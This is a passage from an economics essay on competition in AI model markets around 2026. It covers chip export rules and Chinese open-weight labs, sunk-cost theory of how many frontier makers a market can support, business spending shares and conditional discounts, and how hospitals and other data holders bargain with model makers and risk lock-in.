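The followers also need chips. The OECD working paper *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that prices for a given quality are falling and the number of suppliers is growing, but warns that shortages of data, computing power and skills could still hold back competition. American policy contributes to Chinese companies' shortage of computing power. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of this computing power.

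Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has released a major model about every six months. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.AI's new model could be delayed into 2027 for the same reason.

A longer interval between releases increases a follower's average lag even if each new model is no further behind the leader at release. Suppose a follower's model is four months behind when it comes out, and the leader keeps improving steadily. With a release every six months, the follower is ten months behind just before its next model arrives, and seven months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, it is sixteen months behind at worst and ten on average. Buyers would notice this less if several followers released models at different times, but the new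 rule affects all the Chinese followers at once.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. At the pace METR has measured for closed models, a nine-month lag would let the leaders handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models can, instead of 1.74 times. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the American labs' measures against distillation as a combined threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

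Eight of OpenRouter's ten most popular models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies made seven of those eight. If those companies slow down, buyers outside China, such as a hospital in Brussels, will have fewer good models to run on their own servers.

The forecasts may still be too gloomy. Moonshot's forecast is for losing all its overseas computing, which the rule may not cause. Companies short of chips also have a strong reason to find methods that need less computing. In late November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times the size. American and European developers, who aren't the target of the chip rule, can publish open-weight models too.

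### Ordinary tasks and the hardest ones

For most uses, AI models are already close to commodities. In late 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored 60 or less on the Intelligence Index, although models above 70 were available. Translators used models with an average score of 32, compared with 51 for programmers. Important work didn't always go to expensive models. Customers doing legal work paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens, while those trying to move web pages up Google's rankings paid $1.40.

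Translation was the most concentrated category on OpenRouter, with a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of nearly 8,000. But a dominant seller of cheap translation has little power if its customers could get similar results from dozens of other models. New chip restrictions wouldn't remove those models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A hospital that only needs letters drafted will have at least as many models to choose from as it does today, even if the trailing developers fall much further behind the leaders.

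A user can even run an open model without a hosting company. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model that could run on a single server was ten points behind the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that could run on a single chip was 23 points behind. These models are good enough for many tasks, though running them takes skilled staff. In Mozilla's survey, the rate at which developers got models into regular use was 12 percentage points lower for open models than for closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools, not to the models' abilities.

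Models are less interchangeable on the hardest tasks. On an expert-graded test of professional work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Moonshot's open model K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. But K3 had the top score in website design when it was released, and it came within half a point of OpenAI's Sol on a test of command-line work. The companies that make the models ran most of these tests.

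Buyers spend more on some models than on others, even when the lower-earning model is widely used. DeepSeek's most popular model processed almost a third of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of November 2026. But 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that it received 5.2% of the money spent on coding, one of the largest categories of spending, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

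A task can also be harder than it looks. Summarising a patient's history is probably routine for most patients, but it can be harder when the records span decades. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41%. A hospital that switched to V4-Pro, the cheaper model, could miss an old allergy in a long record and might not find out until someone had prescribed the wrong drug.

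A hospital that needs the best model for such cases has only a few makers to choose from. They compete, and none has stayed ahead for long, so the hospital doesn't depend on a single company. But it can't credibly threaten to switch to an open model when it negotiates. An open model will probably match today's best within a year, but by then the leading makers will be selling something better.

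## Why might the most capable models still concentrate the market?

If rising costs leave only one company building the most capable models in a few years, that company can set its own terms for a hospital that needs the best model. The hospital can still negotiate with competing makers if four or five companies can afford to keep building them.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek predicted that the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They expected intense competition among weaker models. The study was the first draft of their *Concentrating Intelligence*, which came out a year later and describes a very different market.

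### High fixed costs and scarce inputs

If a model costs $1.5 billion to train, a maker with 1 million customers has to recover $1,500 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $15. Serving one more customer costs both about the same, so the larger maker can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model.

One model can also serve many industries. Its maker pays for pre-training once, then a much smaller amount to adapt the model to each kind of work. A company that built a model only for hospitals would have to recover the whole cost from hospitals, while OpenAI can spread it across hospitals, banks, programmers and students.

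Chips and skilled people are scarce as well. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used for leading models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years. Chips became cheaper, but spending still roughly tripled each year. Researchers like to work where they have plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a new lab often has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. Training more researchers takes years, and universities are losing the people who would teach them. In 2022, 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from 21% in 2004.

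In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. OpenAI and Microsoft, whose AI products ran on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of that year, and Google received 7%. By November 2024, sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. The top four labs were so close that people comparing answers preferred the first lab's model to the fourth's only 57.7% of the time. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, ranked third within 17 months.

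Korinek and Vipra therefore described competition as fierce. But the original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and surpassing an old model is much easier than matching the newest one. The count of sixteen is better evidence of how easily labs could catch up with an older model than of how many could build the best one.

The later version still argues that as frontier models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer makers. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra didn't predict whether the market or the costs would grow faster. They suspected that rising costs were already pushing some labs out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff under a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with the startups Adept and Character.ai, respectively.

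### How many makers can a market support?

A training run is a sunk cost. If the model fails, its maker can't sell the run to someone else and get the money back. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007), which first appeared in 1991, explains how such costs limit the number of firms in a market. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the simplest version of the theory:

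N = √(S / F)

N equal firms share a market with total sales of S, so each sells S/N. Each also pays a sunk cost, F, to enter. More rivals mean lower prices, and in this version each firm keeps 1/N of its sales after paying its running costs, which leaves a gross profit of S/N². Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers F, which gives the formula N = √(S/F).

| Market | Total sales (S) | Entry cost (F) | Number of firms | Gross profit of each firm |
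|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small market | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Large market, same entry cost | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Large market, entry cost grows with sales | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

If the entry cost is the price of a basic factory, it stays the same as the market grows, so many more firms can enter. But if firms win customers by spending on research or advertising, a larger market makes winning them more valuable, so every firm spends more and a newcomer has to match that spending. In the last row, there is still no room for an eleventh firm even though sales have grown a hundredfold.

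How far spending escalates depends on how strongly customers respond to it. Suppose prices are fixed and firm i's share of sales is

A_i^γ / (A_1^γ + A_2^γ + … + A_N^γ)

where A_i is the firm's spending on quality and γ measures the response. If γ is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells twice as much. If γ is 1.25, it sells about 2.4 times as much. Whenever γ is above 1, the market can't support more than γ/(γ − 1) firms, however large it becomes, because with more firms their spending on quality would exceed their gross profits. The limit is five firms at a γ of 1.25 and three at 1.5. If γ is 1 or less, there is no such limit.

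Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Where firms competed through advertising, a few large producers dominated even in the biggest countries.

Customers may still benefit. In Ford and Stern's calculations, quality per dollar keeps rising after the number of firms starts to fall, because quality improves faster than prices rise. But quality per dollar is a poor measure of control. A hospital could get a better assistant every year and still have fewer makers to turn to when it dislikes the terms.

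### Are entry costs growing as fast as sales?

Forecasts of training costs vary widely. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train and that the cost was on course to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.5 billion in 2026, rising to $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce.

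Sales have so far grown faster than training costs. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $1.7 billion on using generative AI in 2023 and were spending at a rate of $177 billion a year by September 2026. If the cost of entering the market is the cost of one training run, $130 million in 2023 and $1.5 billion in 2026, Sutton's formula implies that the market could support about four firms in 2023 and eleven in 2026.

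But a frontier lab also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and the next model. Menlo Ventures estimates total spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*). That is 58% of what businesses spend on using AI. In Sutton's formula, the combined entry costs of all firms equal 1/N of sales, where N is the number of firms, so if those costs are 58% of sales, the market has room for fewer than two firms.

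The estimate of eleven is too high, and two is probably too low. The lower estimate leaves out what consumers pay, and labs expect this year's research to earn money from next year's larger sales. Makers of frontier models also seem to keep far more of each sale than the formula assumes. Still, the broader measure of cost better fits a company that wants to lead, because such a company has to keep spending for as long as its rivals do.

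*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains that labs keep spending because customers compare models, so each lab's progress reduces the value of its rivals' existing models. Unlike a sugar refinery, which stays useful after a competitor builds a better one, a model can lose most of its customers within months.

He and colleagues argue that even a small lead in capability can let one firm take the whole market. Suppose a task is worth $12 to a customer if the best model does it and $10 if the runner-up does, and both models cost $1 to run. If the runner-up sells at cost, the customer gains $9. The leader can win the customer by charging just under $3, and still make a profit of almost $2. This result depends on customers agreeing about which model is best. If one model is better at programming and another at long medical records, both will keep some customers.

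*Memory Scarcity* predicts that the market will divide much as the car market does. Frontier labs will sell a luxury product to the minority of customers who need it, and everyone else will use models that match the previous frontier. The cost of building those models is falling toward a few million dollars. Vipra and Korinek predicted a similar division in 2023, and this has been the most accurate part of their forecast so far.

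### Models that help build their successors

A leading lab could also extend its lead by using its own AI for research. Google said in late 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Korinek and Vipra argue that a lab with better internal models than its rivals will build its next model faster, and use that model to build the following one faster still. At the extreme, a lab whose model improved itself without human help could leave every competitor behind.

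The argument holds only if research doesn't get harder too quickly. Suppose each new model takes twice as much research as the last. If each model triples the lab's research speed, the next one takes two-thirds as long to develop as the one before. If each model raises the speed by only 50%, the next one takes a third longer.

Even a strong feedback loop doesn't necessarily lengthen the leader's head start. If two labs follow the same path and one started four months earlier, it stays four months ahead while both accelerate. But as progress speeds up, those four months amount to a larger gap in capability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, a four-month lead means handling tasks 1.4 times as long, and if it doubles every two months, four times as long. To get more than four months ahead, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't have four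 months later, such as more chips.

Chips may also limit how much the loop can do. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips. Suppose a new model would take 12 months to build without AI. The leader's AI does its part of the work ten times as fast as people would, and the follower's does it five times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Leader's time | Follower's time |
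|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 100% | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |

If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, AI that works twice as fast saves the leader less than three weeks. The advantage becomes large only when AI can speed up nearly all of the work.

Ideas also reach rivals through staff who change jobs and through distillation. Korinek and Vipra note that labs publish less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT, which makes catching up harder. But a lab that sells its best model also gives its rivals a research tool. The leader therefore benefits most from the loop while it keeps a model to itself, and it would keep more of that benefit by restricting release for longer.

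So far, comparisons of released models show the gap widening slightly at most. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that open models now lag by four months, up from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. The feedback loop could explain that change, but so could the followers' shortage of chips. The leading labs also keep overtaking one another, which would be surprising if the loop were already working strongly for one of them. However, the argument is about internal models, and outsiders can't see how far ahead those are.

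### Where businesses spend their money

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. The table covers a narrower market, in which businesses pay to connect their own software directly to a model.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index, these three firms only | 2,770 | 4,067 |

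The concentration index rose from a level equivalent to about three and a half equal-sized firms to one equivalent to about two and a half. In both years it was far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. 岳 reports that over the same period, open-weight models' share of American businesses' model use grew from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%.

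The labs have also moved into their customers' business. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports from Menlo's figures that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24 billion of spending on coding tools, or 70%. A year earlier they took about $1 billion, less than a quarter of a much smaller market. Independent companies such as Cursor nearly tripled their sales, to $10.1 billion, but lost share because the labs grew much faster.

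Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, combined its own market estimates with a September 2026 survey of almost 400 American decision-makers. The survey predates Google's latest releases.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) puts Ramp's sample at more than 85,000 American businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for AI from any company. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of the businesses that bought AI. Even if they mainly use one, they already have an account with the other.

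Customers also differ greatly in how much they spend. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Most of these top spenders are in technology, finance and technical services, and they are often venture-backed. A lab would notice immediately if it lost a few of them, so these firms can probably negotiate much better terms than a hospital can.

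The ranking is different for the platforms that companies mainly use to build and coordinate AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 33% of the 162 surveyed companies that named a main platform chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The sample is small, but it suggests that Anthropic's lead in revenue depends heavily on selling models and coding tools.

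### Discounts with conditions

A company with no serious competitors wouldn't need to offer large discounts. In June 2026 OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win back business customers from Anthropic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026). The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic, by contrast, as taking a hard line with customers who had used up the tokens they had bought. These customers had to sign a new contract or pay higher prices, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*.

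By November, Anthropic was offering some large customers discounts of more than 30%. To get the best rates, they had to prove that they spent a set share of their AI budget on Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

Such a condition can make it very expensive to try a rival. Suppose a customer buys AI with a list price of $10 million a year in total, and Anthropic gives it 30% off everything if it buys at least 80% from Anthropic. The customer buys $8 million worth from Anthropic and pays $5.6 million. If it moves another $1 million of work to OpenAI, it loses the discount and pays Anthropic $7 million for less work. OpenAI would have to do the extra work for free and give the customer $1.4 million to make up the difference. Anthropic's actual contracts may be less strict, but any discount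 that depends on a seller's share of the customer's whole budget has some of this effect.

### Anthropic's accounts

Nicolas cites estimates that Anthropic keeps between 65% and 85% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. The higher figure excludes payments to cloud partners and the cost of computing for free users. Even the lower figure is far above the margins of a commodity business.

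Yet almost none of the gross profit is left after other costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. The company had made an operating profit in the second quarter, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Large gross profits spent on research and computing are what Sutton's theory predicts when firms compete on quality, but a young company investing for growth can have similar accounts in almost any industry.

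Anthropic has also committed to much larger costs. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments, with $70 billion due within 12 months. That is slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue Anthropic would take in over those months at its third-quarter pace. The full amount equals about 13 years of revenue at that pace. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

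Few newcomers could raise that much money, so the commitments protect Anthropic's position as long as demand keeps growing, but they could ruin the company if demand stalls. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5%. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms competed at a loss for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

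The companies with the best models today might not be the ones that survive such a shake-out in AI. *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) argues that control over the specialised infrastructure and skills that newcomers need is likely to concentrate the market. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a large cloud business and can pay for research with its income from search advertising, so it could survive several years of poor AI sales more easily than Anthropic.

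### Several leaders or one winner

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the main makers of frontier models. Three years later, the same three companies receive more than two-thirds of business spending on AI, but their order has changed completely. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the 2023 figures and now leads in sales to businesses. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, says that the difficulty of building frontier models gives the top labs a huge advantage, but that no company's lead is permanent.

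The ranking of leading AI companies can change quickly, as Google's did. While its share of business spending was collapsing, Google was preparing the models that returned it to first place. In late October 2026, its Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, although only selected customers could use it. Three weeks later, its newer Gemini 4 Neon ranked third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

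Companies with enough money can still enter the market. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, up from 4.1% in September, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down. Meta introduced its most capable models the same month, but its Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so having the money to compete doesn't guarantee a frontier model. Both newcomers also had exceptional resources, since Meta has a vast advertising business and SpaceXAI has more computing power than almost any other newcomer could buy.

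The evidence therefore fits a small, fairly stable group of leaders much better than a single winner. One company could still come to dominate if its models stayed ahead through several rounds of rivals' releases and those rivals cut back on research because they could no longer recover what they spent on it.

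## Who gains when data holders and model makers depend on each other?

Suppose a hospital and a model maker could together build a tool that predicts which patients will return within a month, but neither could build it alone. The hospital would supply records with known outcomes, and the maker would supply the model. Economists call the records and the model complements because each makes the other more valuable. The tool would earn 100 after all other costs.

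Both inputs are essential, so their importance can't determine how the two sides divide the 100. That depends on how well each could manage without the other. In strategy+business' *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff define

added value = total value with a player − total value without that player

Brandenburger and Stuart show in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that, under certain conditions, no player gets more than its added value when everyone is free to bargain with everyone else. If a player demanded more, the others could drop it and share more among themselves.

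With one hospital and one model, each side has an added value of 100, so the rule allows any division. An even split is plausible if both are equally patient. If a second maker offers an equally good model, the two makers undercut each other and the hospital gets nearly everything. If the only alternative is a free open-weight model with which the tool would earn 80, the hospital can get 80 without the maker of the best model, so that maker can get at most 20.

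The result reverses when there is only one model and two hospitals, either of which could supply the records. The maker can then play the hospitals off against each other and keep nearly all of the 100.

| Situation | Most the first hospital can get | Most the best model's maker can get | First hospital's share if they split the contested part evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one model | 100 | 100 | 50 |
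| One hospital, two equal models | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One hospital, and a free model that would earn 80 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Two hospitals with equal records, one model | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A second hospital whose records would earn 70, one model | 30 | 100 | 15 |

When both sides have rivals, most of the gain can go to the customer. Suppose an insurer values the tool at 100. It would value a version with the free model at 80 and one with another hospital's records at 90. The maker can then get at most 20 and the hospital at most 10, which leaves the insurer with at least 70.

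Brandenburger and Nalebuff use the glass in laptop screens to show that a supplier of something essential can have little added value. Laptops need strong, light glass, but several companies make it. A laptop company would lose little if any one of them disappeared, so each one's added value is a few pennies per laptop.

The hospital and the maker may also have to agree on how to split the revenue before either has invested. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study this kind of bargain between the maker of a general model and a specialist who adapts it. In their illustration, revenue equals the product's performance. The maker gets performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. Under the 80–20 split they agreed on beforehand, the maker receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs. The specialist receives more than the 4 units it added because the maker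 would have earned nothing in that field without it. But when a model serves many fields, the maker loses only one of them if a specialist walks away.

### Charging for access to records

Reddit, a discussion site, began charging for heavy use of its data interface in 2023. Anyone can read its posts, but a company that wants a dependable supply of new ones needs Reddit's cooperation. According to gentic.news, Google pays Reddit $60 million a year under a licensing deal, and OpenAI pays it an estimated $70 million a year. The site also reports that OpenAI pays News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, up to $250 million over five years.

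These sums are useful to the sellers but small for the buyers. Google's annual payment would be 4% of the estimated $1.5 billion cost of training a frontier model in 2026. A share this small is roughly what the added-value rule predicts for text with many partial substitutes. The licences also give Reddit little control, because it can withhold new posts but can't easily remove old ones from a model already trained on them.

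Slack, a workplace messaging service, has a stronger position because a company has only one archive of its messages. In May 2025 its owner, Salesforce, changed the rules for outside software. The new terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies and using the data in large language models, according to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Slack described the change as "reinforcing safeguards". Glean, whose search tool covers many of a company's programs, told customers the change was "hampering your ability to use your data", according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025).

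Slack decides which programs can copy the messages its customers write. Slack (2025) announced the limited release of a real-time search interface that lets outside programs look up messages as needed. If those programs can't keep a copy, they have to sendSlack a request for every question, and Slack can count the requests.

SAP is a German company whose software runs the accounts and supply chains of many large firms. Huxiu's *国外老牌软件开始收过路费* (2026) reports that SAP stopped outside AI agents from calling its interfaces directly, made them go through its own assistant, Joule, and began charging for each call. Customers have shown little interest in SAP's AI. In a survey by a German-speaking user group, only 3% of respondents used it in their daily operations, and 77% of those running any AI used outside tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. SAP objected to the size of the sample. Because leaving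 SAP takes years, it can charge customers for access to their records even if few of them want its assistant.

Salesforce took a different approach with its main product, which stores companies' sales records, by opening it to outside agents and charging about 10 cents per action, according to Huxiu. An agent that needs 20 actions to handle a customer's enquiry would cost $2, plus the cost of the model. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October 2026 that Salesforce would soon make companies register their outside agents, as a step toward charging for them.

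Salesforce is also Anthropic's partner. TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals 'Claudeforce' in major new Anthropic AI deal* describes an August 2026 agreement that brings Claude further into Salesforce's services, with 37 ready-made sales skills. Model makers depend on connectors, the software that lets an assistant read or change records in another program. Claude can't update a Salesforce sales record unless Salesforce gives it access, but blocking Claude would annoy Salesforce customers who already pay for it. A fee per action divides the gain between the two companies and lets them keep working together.

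### Model makers as competitors

A model maker that gets at most 20 from the hospital's tool could try to earn more by selling its own tool. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) describes Anthropic's new tools for particular industries as a threat to companies that build products on its models. OpenAI has started a company to deploy its models in businesses. newscontroller (2026) calls the labs both partners and competitors of Palantir, which builds AI and data systems for governments and businesses.

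Customers can respond by combining several developers' models, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Cursor, which competes with the labs' own coding tools, as an example. Cursor also trains its own models, starting from open weights. In the hospital example, if such training raised what the free model could earn from 80 to 90, the most a lab could charge would fall from 20 to 10. Training its own models gives Cursor better terms when it rents a lab's model, but the lab can still sell directly to Cursor's customers.

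A model maker can lose profit when the companies that use its model compete harder. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses companies that fine-tune the same maker's model with their own data. Harder price competition leads them to use less data for fine-tuning, and it lowers the maker's profit if they also compete strongly on quality. Harder quality competition always raises the maker's profit. A maker that drives prices down with its own product might therefore lead these companies to put less effort into the fine-tuning that made its model useful in their industry.

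Businesses also worry that a lab will learn their trade from their records. Since 2023 OpenAI has said that, unless businesses agree, it doesn't train on what they send through its API, the interface for outside software. Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar promise, though both companies have looser rules for consumer accounts. These promises cover the content of the records, but a lab can still see which industries buy the most tokens and build a product for them.

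### Nadella's and Karp's advice

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the case for data holders in a June 2026 essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*. He wants every company to build a "learning loop" on top of the models it rents. The loop would include private tests of whether a model is getting better at the company's work, private training environments based on that work, and a searchable store of the company's knowledge. For Nadella, the key test of a company's control is whether it can replace the general model without losing the expertise in the loop. He compares the alternative to the outsourcing that hollowed out whole industries. If a few models captured all the value, he writes, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

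The added-value rule supports the core of this advice, because a maker can't charge much to a customer who can easily replace its model. Stanford's hospital, with its router and its own test questions, already has a small version of the loop. But Nadella also expects early builders to have an advantage that is hard to copy "regardless of any new individual model capability". It is hard to believe this will hold for every kind of expertise, because BloombergGPT and Harvey's specialised models soon fell behind general ones.

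In July Nadella added that companies give up knowledge as well as money to use AI. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* summarises his post, which reverses a problem described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but has no need to pay for it after seeing it. Nadella argues that the buyer of AI now has the seller's problem, because a company can't get good results without showing the model what makes its business distinctive. He is particularly concerned about the corrections that staff make when a model is wrong.

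Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Microsoft sells what Nadella recommends. Its cloud service, Azure, had more than $75 billion in revenue in the 2025 financial year and offers over 11,000 models from many makers. Javaid Sofi, writing in *ProMarket*, calls the strategy "commoditize your complement". Microsoft once licensed its operating system to every PC maker that wanted it. The PC makers drove one another's prices down, and Microsoft kept the profit. Cheap, interchangeable models could likewise leave the profit with Azure. Microsoft would also lose something, since it has its own models and held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025.

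Sofi thinks companies should follow the advice and apply it to the cloud too. A learning loop that relies on one cloud's storage and tools is hard to move, even if the model inside it is easy to replace. He also doubts that Nadella's comparison with outsourcing supports his case. Chinese labour received about 1% of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple, which owned the design and the customer relationship, kept 42%. If models become as replaceable as factories, cloud providers may gain much of what model makers lose.

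In a CNBC interview on 1 July 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said angrily that businesses believe they are paying for tokens without getting any value while AI labs take their intellectual property (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'*, 2026). He wants customers to ask who owns their data, where it is stored and whether the lab plans to enter their business.

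Karp also asks why a lab that could make a customer $1 billion would charge for tokens instead of demanding 30% of the gain. The hospital example suggests that a lab can't demand 30% if another company offers an equally good model, however much the customer gains. Low token prices are therefore poor evidence that the tokens are worthless.

Palantir sells software that connects a model to a company's records, limits what the model can reach and lets the customer change models. Karp says in the interview that he is "profiting from this", and he accepts that a closed model could be safe on the right terms. Investors had worried that businesses would use the labs' products instead of Palantir's, according to Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (2026). The labs dispute the charge that they take customers' data. Palantir's growth shows strong demand for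 its software, but customers could want it whether or not the charge is true.

### The cost of leaving

A customer's alternative is worth less if switching to it is expensive. Suppose the hospital can earn 100 with the best model or 80 with the free one, but switching would require spending 15 to rebuild its software. Its alternative is then worth 65, so the maker can get up to 35 instead of 20, without improving the model.

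Xu and colleagues analyse how a model maker might make it harder for customers to switch to a rival. In their theory, a customer gets better at adapting a model by using it, and some of that skill is useless with a rival's model. The maker sets its fee and decides how much technical information and how many tools to publish. Publishing more helps the customer now but also makes a rival's model easier to adopt later.

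The model maker's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns from using the model. If the customer learns little, the maker charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the customer leave when a rival arrives. If the customer learns more, the maker keeps the fee high but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the maker cuts the fee to encourage heavy use, then recovers the money once the customer is locked in. A low fee can therefore be the start of lock-in as well as a sign of competition. The customer is harder to keep when what it learns also applies to other models.

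A hospital that switches model makers can easily reuse its test questions, but it may have more trouble moving the setup of its AI agents, because the platform that coordinates them can also hold their permissions, instructions and connections to other software. In the August 2026 survey that Marshall reports, 69% of the companies using OpenAI's agent platform (52 of 75) had made it their main one, compared with 38% (17 of 45) for Anthropic's. About a quarter of all the companies surveyed expected to control their agents mainly through a model maker's service by the end of the year.

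These figures show where companies are building, but not how hard it would be for them to leave. The most popular platform was Microsoft's in spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Each survey had a different sample, so these changes may not reflect companies switching platforms. When companies named their main concern about giving a model maker this role, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in.

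Stephen Messer, a software founder, warns in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) that agent platforms could lock in their customers as Oracle's databases did. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works with any supplier's product, but Oracle added its own language for writing procedures, and customers used it for decades of business rules. To leave, they had to rewrite all of that code. Messer also reports that the share of companies using three or more families of AI models has risen from 68% to 81%. This doesn't contradict his warning, because companies that can switch models may still be tied to a platform by what they have built on it. Messer has a commercial interest in the argument, since he co-founded an AI company that he praises in the article.

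Labs are also winning money that businesses used to spend on older software. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that AI providers accounted for 8% of spending by customers of Zip, which makes purchasing software. The figure includes Cursor and Sierra, which build applications, so the model makers' own share is smaller. Older companies are cutting prices to keep their customers. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* names Microsoft, Amazon, Workday and Figma among those offering new discounts on AI products. SAP and Salesforce are doing the opposite with access to records, for which customers have few alternatives.

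The labs can lose this money too. Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026) describes businesses that have begun watching their AI bills and moving work to cheaper models. It quotes, among others, the head of Factory, a company whose software picks the most cost-effective model for each task.

### Owning several stages of the supply chain

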